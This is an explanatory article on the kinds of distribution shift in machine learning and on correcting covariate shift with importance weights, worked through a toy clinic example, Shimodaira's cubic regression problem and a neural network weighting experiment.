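# Kinds of distribution shift: covariate, label, concept, subpopulation, domain and temporal shift

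## What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictor and the data it receives in use. Textbook machine learning assumes that training examples and later cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. In practice, this assumption often fails. For example, spammers change their wording after a spam filter is finished, or a hospital adopts a diagnostic model from another hospital whose patients are much younger. The predictor stays the same, but its error rate may be quite different.

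How to handle a distribution shift depends on what changed, so researchers sort shifts into kinds. Six common names are covariate, label, concept, subpopulation, domain and temporal shift. An imaginary clinic with one symptom and one disease can illustrate what they mean.

### The clinic's table

A predictor is a function f that takes an input X and returns a guess at a label Y. At the clinic the input is whether a patient has fever and the label is whether the patient has the disease. Ten percent of the patients are ill. Of the ill, 90% have fever; of the well, who come with colds and sprained ankles, 20% do. In 1,000 patients that makes:

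| | Ill | Well | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| No fever | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Dividing the four inner cells by 1,000 gives the joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of input and label. Every other probability can be calculated from it. The probability that a patient has fever, P(fever), is 0.27. Of the 270 patients with fever, 90 are ill, so the probability of illness given fever, P(ill|fever), is 1/3. Of the 730 without fever, 10 are ill, so P(ill|no fever) is about 0.014.

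To compare predictors one needs a loss, a number for how bad a guess is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over the whole distribution,

R(f) = Σ P(x,y) · L(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all combinations of input and label. With the simple loss the risk is just the error rate. The rule "everyone is well" goes wrong on the 100 ill patients, a risk of 0.10. The rule "fever means ill" goes wrong on 180 well patients with fever and 10 ill patients without, a risk of 0.19. The lazy rule wins, because two out of three patients with fever do not have the disease. (A real clinic would hardly want this loss. If a missed illness counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the risks become 1.0 and 0.28 and the fever rule wins. The plain error rate keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.)

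In practice, trainers have only a sample from P(X,Y). They usually pick the predictor with the smallest average loss on that sample, a procedure called empirical risk minimization (ERM). With enough data, ERM yields a predictor with low risk under the source distribution P, which produced the training data. But users care about the predictor's risk under the target distribution Q, which produces the cases it is used on, and low risk under P does not guarantee low risk under Q.

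There are two ways to take the joint distribution apart:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

The product P(Y|X)P(X) starts from the input. A patient has a fever with probability 0.27 and, given a fever, is ill with probability 1/3, so the probability of being ill with a fever is 0.09. The product P(X|Y)P(Y) starts from the label. A patient is ill with probability 0.10 and, given illness, has a fever with probability 0.90, which again gives 0.09. Both products describe the same table, but they split it into different factors, and a shift may change one factor while the other stays the same.

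Say a nurse starts to answer the clinic's phone and tells many callers without fever to stay at home, until half of those who come have fever. She asks about nothing else, so a patient with fever is exactly as likely to be ill as before. P(X) has moved and P(Y|X) has not. This is covariate shift, "covariate" being a statistician's word for an input. Or say an outbreak raises the share of ill patients from 10% to 30%, while the disease itself still gives fever to 90% of those who have it. P(Y) has moved and P(X|Y) has not, which is label shift. Or the health authority widens its definition of the disease, so that 60% of patients with fever now count as ill. The same people walk in with the same temperatures, but P(Y|X) is different, and that is concept shift. Here is what happens to all the numbers:

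| | Source | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(fever) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| P(ill given fever) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| P(ill given no fever) | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.014 |
| P(ill) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| P(fever given ill) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| P(fever given well) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Risk of "everyone is well" | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
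| Risk of "fever means ill" | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Each column shows more changes than its name suggests. The nurse's phone calls produce a pure covariate shift, yet the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 17%, and someone who tracked only that share would suspect an outbreak.

The two risk rows also show that a drop in accuracy does not by itself mean that the predictor needs repair. Under the covariate shift, the error rate of "everyone is well" rises from 10% to 17% because the patients are harder to judge, but no other rule that uses only fever does better. Under the label shift and the concept shift, the ranking of the two rules flips, so a clinic that keeps the old rule makes errors it could avoid.

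Label shift also changes P(ill|fever), from 0.33 to 0.66. If concept shift meant only that P(Y|X) changes, it would include all label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each class is, separates the two by requiring that P(X|Y) also change under concept shift. This matches the usage of most people, who call a change in P(Y|X) label shift if new class frequencies fully explain it and concept shift otherwise.

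### Six names, two ways of naming

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | The nurse on the phone |
| Label shift (prior probability shift, target shift) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | An outbreak |
| Concept shift (Y-given-X shift, posterior drift) | P(Y given X), beyond what new class frequencies explain | P(X), in the stricter definitions | A wider definition of the disease |
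| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups in the population | The groups, and the relations inside each | More adults, fewer children |
| Domain shift | The data come from a new source, absent from training | Nothing in general | Another clinic with other thermometers |
| Temporal shift | The data are later than the training data | Nothing in general | The same clinic five years on |

Covariate, label and concept shift are named for the factor of the joint distribution that changes, while subpopulation, domain and temporal shift are named for where the difference comes from, whichever factors change. The same shift can therefore have a name of each kind, such as covariate shift and temporal shift.

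The same shift can be classified differently depending on which variables are recorded. Suppose half of the clinic's 1,000 patients are children. Fever is common in children and usually harmless. Of the children, 180 have fever and 30 of those are ill, or one in six. Of the adults, 90 have fever and 60 of those are ill, or two in three. Together these give the 270 patients with fever and the 90 ill among them in the original table. Now the neighbourhood ages, and 80% of the patients are adults. Of 1,000 patients, 144 are adults with fever, 96 of them ill, and 72 are children with fever, 12 of them ill. P(ill|fever) has risen from 1/3 to 108/216, or 1/2, although the chance of illness within each age group is the same as before, with or without fever. This is a subpopulation shift by origin. If the clinic records only fever, it is also a concept shift, because P(Y|X) has changed. If the input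 also includes age, P(Y|X) is unchanged and the same event is a covariate shift.

González and colleagues describe a real setting of this type. Ecologists estimate from underwater photographs how common certain kinds of plankton are, grouping the many species into broad classes. A bloom of one species changes what its broad class typically looks like, so it is a plain label shift if the labels are species but not if they are the broad classes. They also show that covariate and label shift can coincide when the input determines the label. If every ill patient had fever and no well patient did, an outbreak would change P(X) and P(Y) but leave P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) the same, so it would be both a covariate shift and a label shift.

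How to address a shift depends partly on its origin, which the factor names don't identify. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give a plausible hypothetical example in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. A model for predicting sepsis works at the hospital that built it but fails at another. Investigators find that the inputs are distributed differently there and reweight the training data to match, which barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the instruments. Butler and colleagues sort clinical shifts by origin rather than by factor, into changes in the patients, changes in how institutions select, treat and record them, and changes in what the records mean. One of their examples of changed meaning is COVID-19, which had no diagnosis code of its own in the ICD-10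 classification until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or respiratory distress. This is a concept shift with a temporal origin.

Temporal shift can involve any mixture of the other kinds. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tests how the performance of image and text models changes over time, using data that span decades. One of its datasets holds 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to predict each student's recorded sex. The two classes stay roughly balanced, so label shift plays little part, but hair and clothing change a great deal. In another dataset, of scientific abstracts sorted by subject, both the mix of subjects and the vocabulary change, which Holzinger and Colletti describe as label shift and covariate shift together.

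### How the names came about

The term covariate shift goes back to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The first attempt to lay out the kinds side by side came in 2009 in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. "Dataset shift" is another name for distribution shift. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey lists six kinds, which differ from the six above: simple covariate shift, prior probability shift (label shift), sample selection bias, imbalanced data, domain shift and source component shift. He gives each a small causal model of how the data arise. In his example of covariate shift, smoking habits influence who has lung cancer five years later. A smoking ban changes the habits, but the risk for any given habit stays the same. In his example of label shift, whether a message is spam influences which words are in it.

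Some of Storkey's terms have since changed meaning. In his chapter, domain shift means only a change in measurement. The mapping from an unobserved quantity to the recorded number differs between training and use, as when two cameras render the same scene with different brightness curves. Today the term covers any new source of data. His source component shift, where the data come from several sources whose shares vary, is the closest precursor of subpopulation shift. For example, a product may come from several factories in proportions that depend on the retailer. His list does not include concept shift.

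Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, surveyed the terminology and found it inconsistent. Some of the definitions of covariate shift they quote keep P(Y|X) fixed, while one lets it change. They proposed standard definitions based on the direction of cause. In X→Y problems the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In Y→X problems the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. They define covariate shift as a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed, occurring only in X→Y problems, and prior probability shift as a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed, occurring only in Y→X problems. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed in X→Y problems, or a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed in Y→X problems. In the clinic example, a new strain that gives fever to only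 60% of the ill would be a Y→X concept shift. When P(X) and P(Y|X) both change in an X→Y problem, or P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change in a Y→X problem, they write that the shifts are so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". They add that such cases are rarer than the others.

The formulas have held up better than the causal condition, as the clinic example shows. The disease causes fever, so the clinic is a Y→X problem, and on a strict reading covariate shift cannot happen there. Yet the nurse's phone screening produces exactly the pattern of covariate shift. It changes both factors of P(X|Y)P(Y): P(fever|ill) rises from 0.90 to 0.96, P(fever|well) from 0.20 to 0.40, and P(ill) from 0.10 to 0.17. That would put it among the impossible cases, although it is the most harmless shift in the table and requires no new rule. The direction of cause is more useful for predicting which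 shift to expect than for defining the shifts.

Joint changes seem to be common, despite the claim that they are rare. Butler and colleagues hold that they are "more common than not in healthcare", and Holzinger and Colletti write that covariate, label and concept drift "rarely occur in isolation". These are general judgements more than measurements, but people who work with real data seem to agree with them. The vocabulary is also inconsistent, even in the paper that set out to standardise it. In their closing summary, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define prior probability shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, which contradicts their earlier definition.

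*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025), a study of learned traffic-light control, also incorrectly defines label shift as a change in P(Y) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. At the clinic, this would mean that the share of ill patients rises to 30% while P(ill|fever) stays at 1/3 and P(ill|no fever) at 0.014. This requires about 90% of the patients to have fever, compared with 41% in an actual outbreak. In general, if P(Y) changes and P(Y|X) does not, P(X) must have changed, so "label shift" on this definition is always a covariate shift. A method built for standard label shift would wrongly assume that P(X|Y) is constant.

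*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the standard formula for label shift, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, but illustrates it with a class that was absent from training. The formula does not cover that case, because the training distribution has no P(X|Y) for a class it does not contain.

Definitions of concept shift also vary. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, from the same year, requires that P(X) stay the same, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues do for X→Y problems, whereas the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that P(Y|X) change. A shift that changes both is a concept shift in the survey but has no name in the other paper. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the data over time, including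 covariate shift, which it calls "virtual" drift. González and colleagues count at least seven other names for label shift, including "global drift" and "class-prior change". Because the terms vary, it is safer to check the formula in each paper than to rely on the name.

### What a correction needs

Correcting a shift means using knowledge about the target to choose a predictor with lower risk there. After the outbreak, this means learning that P(ill|fever) is now 0.66 and switching from "everyone is well" to "fever means ill", which cuts the error rate from 30% to 17%. No rule based on fever alone can get back to the old 10% with these patients. A more modest aim is to learn the current predictor's risk in the target without changing the predictor.

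The options for handling a shift depend on the available data. A learner always has labeled examples from the source. These alone contain no information about the target, so the most a learner can do with them is look for a predictor that would perform well under many possible changes.

Often there are also target inputs without labels, such as temperature readings from patients who have not yet been diagnosed. These show how P(X) has changed. We can use them to estimate importance weights (the ratios of target to source probability used to reweight the training examples) if we assume covariate shift, or the new class frequencies if we assume label shift. These estimates can be wrong if the assumption is wrong. After the authority widened its definition of the disease, 27% of the patients had fever, the same as before, but P(ill|fever) had nearly doubled. Unlabelled temperature readings from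 that clinic, however many, would not have shown this change.

Target labels settle such matters directly. Diagnoses for 100 patients with fever are enough to tell 0.60 from 0.33, a gap of more than five standard errors. Storkey thinks even a few labels are so informative that a practitioner "would be negligent not to check a model" in its real environment before releasing it. He makes an exception for one-off forecasts, such as predicting an election, where the labels arrive too late to be useful. For concept shift, González and colleagues see no alternative to retraining the model, possibly on new labelled examples.

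Group labels record which part of the population an example belongs to. If the clinic has noted each patient's age and knows that 80% of its patients are now adults, it can count each adult in the old table 1.6 times and each child 0.4 times. That gives 108 ill and 108 well patients with fever, so P(ill|fever) = 1/2, without any new diagnoses. Without the ages, the clinic knows only that the share of patients with fever has fallen from 27% to 21.6%. If it assumed label shift, it would conclude that only about 2% of patients are ill, when the true share has risen to nearly 12%.

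## Covariate shift: a line fitted to the wrong range of inputs

The clinic could keep its old rule after the nurse's phone calls changed the mix of patients, but covariate shift can do more harm. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which introduced the term, gives a small regression problem in which the slope of the best-fitting line changes sign although P(Y|X) stays the same.

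In this problem the label is a number that follows the input along a curve:

y = x³ − x + noise.

The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The source inputs are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The predictor has to be a straight line, and the loss is the squared error. Kanamori and Shimodaira use the same set-up, with 100 training points, in a chapter of the 2009 book on dataset shift.

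The curve falls between x = −0.58 and x = 0.58 and rises on both sides. About 95% of the target inputs lie in this range, but 44% of the source inputs lie to the right of it, where the curve climbs more and more steeply. No straight line fits both parts, so the best line depends on where the inputs are.

With normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best line equals the average steepness of the curve, and the steepness at x is 3x² − 1. On the source the average of x² is 0.5 (the variance, 0.25, plus the square of the mean, also 0.25), so the slope is 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. On the target the average of x² is only 0.09, and the slope is 3 × 0.09 − 1 = −0.73. The full lines are −0.25 + 0.5x and −0.73x. Their average squared errors, noise included, are:

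| Predictor | Error on the source | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Best line on the source, −0.25 + 0.5x | 0.465 | 0.293 |
| Best line on the target, −0.73x | 0.976 | 0.094 |
| Always 0 | 0.528 | 0.142 |
| The true curve, x³ − x | 0.090 | 0.090 |

On the target, the line fitted to the source has three times the error of the best line, and always predicting 0 would give a lower error. Yet the fitted line's error is lower on the target than on the source, because the target inputs avoid the steep right-hand end of the curve, where the line does worst. Someone who looked only at the change in error from source to target would think the predictor had improved.

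### Why a correct model needs no correction

A cubic curve with free coefficients would have avoided this problem. At any given x, the expected squared error of a prediction is 0.09 from the noise plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true curve. The true curve makes that distance zero at every x, so it has the lowest risk under any distribution of inputs. Given enough data, a cubic fitted to the source converges to the true curve, provided that the source inputs vary enough to determine the coefficients.

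The same holds for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter that makes the observed labels most probable. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3*. At each x, the true parameter has an average log-likelihood at least as high as any other parameter's. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is never negative, so its average over any set of inputs is never negative either. The clinic's old rule still worked for the same reason. With one yes-or-no input there are only four possible rules, the clinic could choose among all of them, and the best guess for a patient with fever does not depend on how many such patients there are.

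Statisticians call a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y|X), and misspecified otherwise. Shimodaira proved that ordinary maximum likelihood is the best choice for large samples when the model is correctly specified, so a correction would only add noise. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) study whether a correction is needed for kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit very flexible curves. In practice nobody knows that a model is correctly specified, and the reason to use a correction is that we suspect the model is too simple.

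Even when a model is correct, estimating how well it will do on the target distribution requires a correction. Hou and Xia (2026) note in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* that the best predictor may be the same for the source and target distributions, but an unbiased estimate of the target risk generally requires weights. At the clinic, the best rule stayed the same, but its error rate rose.

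### Reweighting the source

The correction starts from the target risk and rewrites it as an average over the source. Under covariate shift Q(y|x) = P(y|x), so

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x) P(y|x) L(f(x), y)

= Σ P(x) P(y|x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · L(f(x), y)

= the source average of w(x) · L(f(x), y), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. For continuous inputs the formula is the same, with densities in place of probabilities and an integral in place of the sum. At the clinic, fever rose from 27% to 50% of patients, so a patient with fever gets the weight 0.50/0.27 = 1.85 and a patient without gets 0.50/0.73 = 0.68. "Everyone is well" was wrong about 90 patients with fever and 10 without. With the weights, these errors count as 90 × 1.85 + 10 × 0.68, or about 173 in 1,000, which matches the 17% error rate the clinic later had. The calculation doesn't need any diagnoses made after the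 nurse started.

In Shimodaira's problem the weight is

w(x) = (5/3) · exp(0.5 − 2x − 3.56x²).

The weight w(x) peaks at about 3.6 near x = −0.28, then falls to 0.42 at the centre of the source and 0.01 at x = 1. Weighted least squares fits the line that minimizes the sum of w(x)(y − a − bx)² over the training points, so it practically ignores the steep part of the curve. Kanamori and Shimodaira found that the weighted line from their 100 source points nearly coincided with an ordinary line fitted to 100 new points from the target. With unlimited data, the weighted line would be y = −0.73x.

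The derivation relies on three conditions. P(Y|X) must be the same in source and target, because the second line uses the source's labels for the target's inputs. The distributions must overlap, meaning that P(x) is positive wherever Q(x) is, because otherwise w(x) is undefined. The ratio w(x) must also be known or possible to estimate.

A constructed example by Shai Ben-David, in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, shows that a classifier can fail completely when source and target inputs don't overlap. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if the 100th decimal digit is odd and 0 if it is even. The source contains only inputs where that digit is odd, and the target only inputs where it is even. The rule "always 1" is then perfect on the source and always wrong on the target, although P(Y|X) is the same in both. Histograms of the two sets of inputs would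 look identical, so they would not reveal the problem.

### What the weights cost

Uneven weights make an average noisier. The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For large n it is close to n/E_P[w²], where E_P[w²] is the average squared weight under the source distribution. In Shimodaira's problem E_P[w²] is about 2.4, so the 100 weighted points carry roughly as much information as 42 unweighted ones.

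E_P[w²] also governs how far one can trust a weighted estimate of risk. Take one fixed predictor, a loss between 0 and 1, and weights no larger than M. Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expectation, then guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

R_Q(f) ≤ weighted source average + √(2 E_P[w²] ln(1/δ)/n) + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n).

With Shimodaira's weights, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the two added terms total 0.45, compared with 0.26 if all weights were 1. With 10,000 examples, the totals are 0.039 and 0.025. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove upper and lower bounds for learning with bounded weights. They also show that a guarantee is possible when there is no largest weight M, as long as the second moment E_P[w²] is finite. They connect this condition to the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart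 two distributions are.

That condition can fail even in very ordinary-looking cases. Swap source and target in Shimodaira's problem, so that the training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 and the target inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Both densities are positive on the whole number line, so the formal overlap condition holds in this direction too. But E_P[w²] is now infinite. (For two normal distributions it is finite only if the target's variance is less than twice the source's. Here the variances are 0.25 and 0.09.)

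More than a fifth of the target inputs lie above 0.9, but a sample of 100 source inputs contains only 0.13 such points on average, and seven samples out of eight contain none. Without a point in that range, no weighting can recover what the curve does there. In the remaining one sample in eight, a point there gets a weight of 39 if it is at 0.9 and 671 if it is at 1.2, and it pulls the fitted line in the direction of its own noise. The weighted average is still right in expectation, but a typical sample gives an answer that is far off.

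So two distributions can cover the same inputs and still overlap too little to be useful, and comparing E_P[w²] with the sample size is a better guide to usable overlap than checking for shared coverage. The largest weight is also a poor guide. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a source spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target with density −ln(x). The weight grows without limit as x approaches 0, yet E_P[w²] is exactly 2, so this unbounded case is slightly easier than Shimodaira's bounded one. By contrast, a simulation by Hou and Xia has a source centred at −1 and a target centred at 1, both cut off at −2 and 2, and its weights are bounded, but by a number in the millions.

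### Where the ratio comes from

Sometimes the ratio is known by design. In a survey the statistician decides whom to sample, and in an experiment the experimenter decides which inputs to test. More often the source is a filtered sample of the population one cares about, a situation called sample selection bias. If s = 1 marks the people who got into the sample, and selection depends only on the recorded input, then Bayes' rule gives

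w(x) = P(s=1)/P(s=1|x),

so each example counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Bianca Zadrozny proposed this correction for classifiers in 2004. It fails when selection also depends on something related to the label that nobody recorded. Gretton, Smola and colleagues, in another chapter of the 2009 book, give the example of breast cancer screening, where most participants are middle-aged and have attended before. Their age is a matter of P(X), but women with a recent clean scan also have less cancer than others of the same age, so P(Y|X) differs too unless the input includes the screening history. The economist James Heckman dealt with this harder kind of selection in the 1970s. Wages, for instance, are visible only for people who accept a job, and whether they accept depends on the wage. He modelled the selection itself, which requires assumptions about the unrecorded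 influences.

When the selection probabilities are unknown, the ratio has to be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Most methods estimate it directly, because estimating the two densities separately and dividing them can magnify errors. Gretton and colleagues warn that where the source density is low, a small error in it becomes a huge error in the weight.

One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the training set has equal numbers of each, and c(x) is the probability that an input x comes from the target, then c(x) = Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), so w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)). In Shimodaira's problem, an input at x = 0 comes from the target with probability 0.73, which gives a weight of 2.75. Logistic regression on x and x² has the right form here because log w(x) is quadratic in x. If the numbers are unequal, w(x) is c(x)/(1 − c(x)) multiplied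 by the ratio of source to target sample size.

Kernel mean matching, the method of Gretton and colleagues, finds weights for the source points without modelling probabilities. It chooses them so that weighted averages over the source points match plain averages over the target points. Many sets of weights would match the average of x alone, so the method matches the averages of a very large set of functions of x at once. A kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs, makes this computable. The weights are found by solving a quadratic program that keeps each weight between 0 and a cap B and their average at about 1.

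The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) builds w(x) as a sum of bell-shaped bumps with non-negative heights. It sets the heights to maximize the average of ln w(x) over the target inputs while keeping the average of w(x) over the source inputs at 1. This brings the reweighted source density w(x)P(x) as close as possible to Q(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Estimated weights need not be worse than the true ones. Gretton and colleagues reran Shimodaira's problem 100 times with 100 source and 100 target points. Kernel mean matching had a lower average error than the exact ratio of the two densities. This is presumably because it balances the particular points drawn, while the exact ratio balances them only on average across draws.

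Their experiments on real data agree with the theory about when weights matter. In one, they trained a support vector machine to tell benign from malignant tumours, using a data set of 699 cases described by nine measurements. They skewed the training data on purpose, keeping cases with a low value of one measurement with probability 0.2 and the rest with probability 0.8. Then they varied how smooth the classifier's boundary had to be. When they forced it to be very smooth, and so too simple, the unweighted error was sometimes extremely high, and reweighting brought it close to the error of a well-tuned classifier. At the well-tuned settings, reweighting had no consistent effect and often made the results slightly worse.

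### Correcting less than fully

Using the full weights increases variance and using none leaves bias, so a compromise can do better than either. Shimodaira proposed flattening the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0, which weights every point equally, and 1, which applies the full correction. To choose λ, he derived an information criterion, related to Akaike's, that adds a penalty for variance to the weighted error on the training data. As λ increases, the weighted error falls and the penalty rises.

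For the 100 points of Kanamori and Shimodaira, the criterion was lowest at λ = 0.56. With that exponent and unlimited data, the line's slope would approach −0.59 instead of −0.73, but the effective sample size rises from 42 to 58. The trade looks worthwhile because the bias adds only about 0.002 to the squared error on the target. In another simulation, where the experimenter chose most of the inputs, they gradually moved the true relationship away from a quadratic model. The criterion was lowest at a λ near 0 when the model was almost correct, and at values approaching 1 as the departure grew.

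Picking a single λ from one sample is noisy. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit the model at a range of exponents and average the results, using the data to set each fit's share. They prove that for a misspecified model the average does as well, in the limit, as the best mixture of the candidates. For a correct model the shares concentrate near λ = 0, so the user need not know beforehand whether the model is correct. In their simulations and one application, the method often but not always beat rules that select one exponent. The theory covers models that are linear combinations of a fixed number of functions of the input, and it assumes that the shift is a covariate shift.

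Clipping, a cruder and very common method, replaces every weight above a threshold τ with τ. This introduces bias by underweighting inputs that are typical of the target and rare in the source, but it prevents any single point from dominating the fit. In the simulation by Hou and Xia with weights in the millions, clipping made the errors of weighted kernel ridge regression much more stable over 200 repetitions. They also use clipped weights to build confidence sets for the true curve on the target inputs.

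Theory has often assumed that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. Liu and colleagues drop both assumptions. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target. With a half-and-half mixture it equals 2w/(w + 1), which cannot exceed 2. They then clip this estimate before converting it back to w, because the conversion magnifies errors near 2. A relative ratio of 1.98 corresponds to a weight of 99, and one of 1.99 to a weight of 199. The final predictor learns at a nearly optimal rate under conditions that include a finite moment of w of some order above 2 and a supply of unlabelled inputs that grows as a power of the number of labelled ones. The swapped version of Shimodaira's problem fails the moment condition, because only moments of order below about 1.56 are finite there.

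### Many inputs

Suppose that a predictor receives ten independent inputs instead of one, each with the source and target distributions of Shimodaira's problem. Each example's weight is then the product of ten single-input weights, and the second moments multiply too, so E_P[w²] becomes 2.4 to the tenth power, about 6,200. The effective sample size of 100,000 training examples is then about 16, even though no single input has shifted further than before.

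Researchers in causal inference have the same problem when they compare treated with untreated people. They often assume strict overlap, meaning that a person's probability of treatment, given the recorded characteristics, always stays between some η and 1 − η. If being treated corresponds to coming from the target, and the samples are of equal size, η = 0.1 means that no weight exceeds 9. In *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, D'Amour and colleagues (2017) show that this condition on individuals also restricts how much the two populations can differ as a whole. They prove that, in several cases, strict overlap forces the difference between the groups' means, averaged over the characteristics, towards zero as the number of characteristics grows.

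For example, suppose the d inputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean of input j shifts by m_j. Then E_P[w²] is exp(m_1² + … + m_d²). If no weight exceeds 9, E_P[w²] cannot exceed 9 either. This weaker requirement alone limits the sum of the squared shifts to ln 9, or about 2.2, so the average shift is at most √(2.2/d). That is 0.15 standard deviations with 100 inputs and 0.015 with 10,000. One input can still shift a lot, but many cannot shift moderately at the same time. Dependence between inputs can loosen the limit, since a hundred copies of the same measurement can all shift as far as one could alone.

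This puts two of the conditions for reweighting in conflict. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that in treatment studies, recording more characteristics makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing but less plausible that the groups overlap. At the clinic with the ageing neighbourhood, P(Y|X) stayed the same only when the records included age. Adding more characteristics like age makes it safer to assume that P(Y|X) stays the same, but it also makes the weights larger.

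Two remedies are common. Trimming leaves out the region where source and target hardly overlap. This makes the weights manageable, but the resulting estimate applies to a smaller population than the one the predictor will serve. The other remedy maps the inputs to a few features on which source and target look alike. Ben-David points out that this gains similarity by giving up the covariate shift assumption, where it held for the original inputs. For example, if a clinic removed age from its records, source and target would overlap better, but P(ill|fever) would change as the neighbourhood grew older.

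## Importance weights in neural networks: the cat and dog experiment

A straight line cannot fit a cubic curve everywhere, so it must trade off errors in one region against errors in another, and importance weights determine where the errors fall. A large neural network may not face this trade-off, because it can fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested the effect of importance weights in that case in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

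The experiment used 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to train convolutional networks, a type common for images, to tell the two animals apart. The loss weighted the two classes in one of 17 ratios, from 1:256 to 256:1. For each ratio, nine networks started from different random points and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Class weights like these correct for label shift, but they enter the loss in the same way as weights for covariate shift.

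Byrd and Lipton measured the share of test images that each network classified as dogs. A heavier weight on dogs should raise this share, and early in training it did. The shares for the different weights then converged, and after 1,000 epochs they found no clear relation between weight and share. All the networks had a test accuracy between 80% and 85%. The result was the same for images from the other eight classes, such as frogs and trucks.

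Two networks can label the same share of images as dogs but disagree about which ones, so Byrd and Lipton also compared predictions on individual images. For each of the 17 weightings, they had the nine networks trained with it vote on each test image. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on an image's label. Among nine networks with the same weighting, the average agreement was 78%. Changing the weights therefore seems to have mattered no more than changing the random initialization. The comparison is not quite even, though, because a vote of nine networks varies less than a single network's prediction.

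The effect faded slowly, and the shares began to converge only long after the networks had reached perfect accuracy on the training set. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights the share of "same" answers took over 100 epochs to settle, so the weights still had an effect at the usual stopping point.

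### Why the effect fades

An example with two data points shows the mechanism. Put a dog at x = 1 and a cat at x = −1, and let the classifier compute ax + b and answer "dog" if the result is positive. The boundary between the two answers is at x = −b/a. The dog's margin is a + b and the cat's is a − b, and an example is on the right side of the boundary if its margin is positive. Take e^(−margin) as the loss, which is nearly the same as the usual logistic loss once margins are large. If the dog has weight 256, the total loss is

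256 · e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−(a−b)).

Once both margins are positive, doubling a and b doubles the margins and lowers the loss. No values of a and b minimize the loss, so training keeps increasing the margins and the loss approaches zero, with or without the weight. Because 256 is about e^5.5, the weight has about the same effect on the loss as subtracting 5.5 from the dog's margin. This shift is large when margins are around 5 and very small when they are around 500.

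If gradient descent starts at a = b = 0 and takes very small steps, the dog's margin at time t is ln(1 + 512t) and the cat's is ln(1 + 2t). The boundary moves as follows:

| Training time t | Dog's margin | Cat's margin | Boundary | Share of the range from −1 to 1 classified as dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 1.1 | −0.70 | 85% |
| 100 | 10.8 | 5.3 | −0.34 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 9.9 | −0.22 | 61% |
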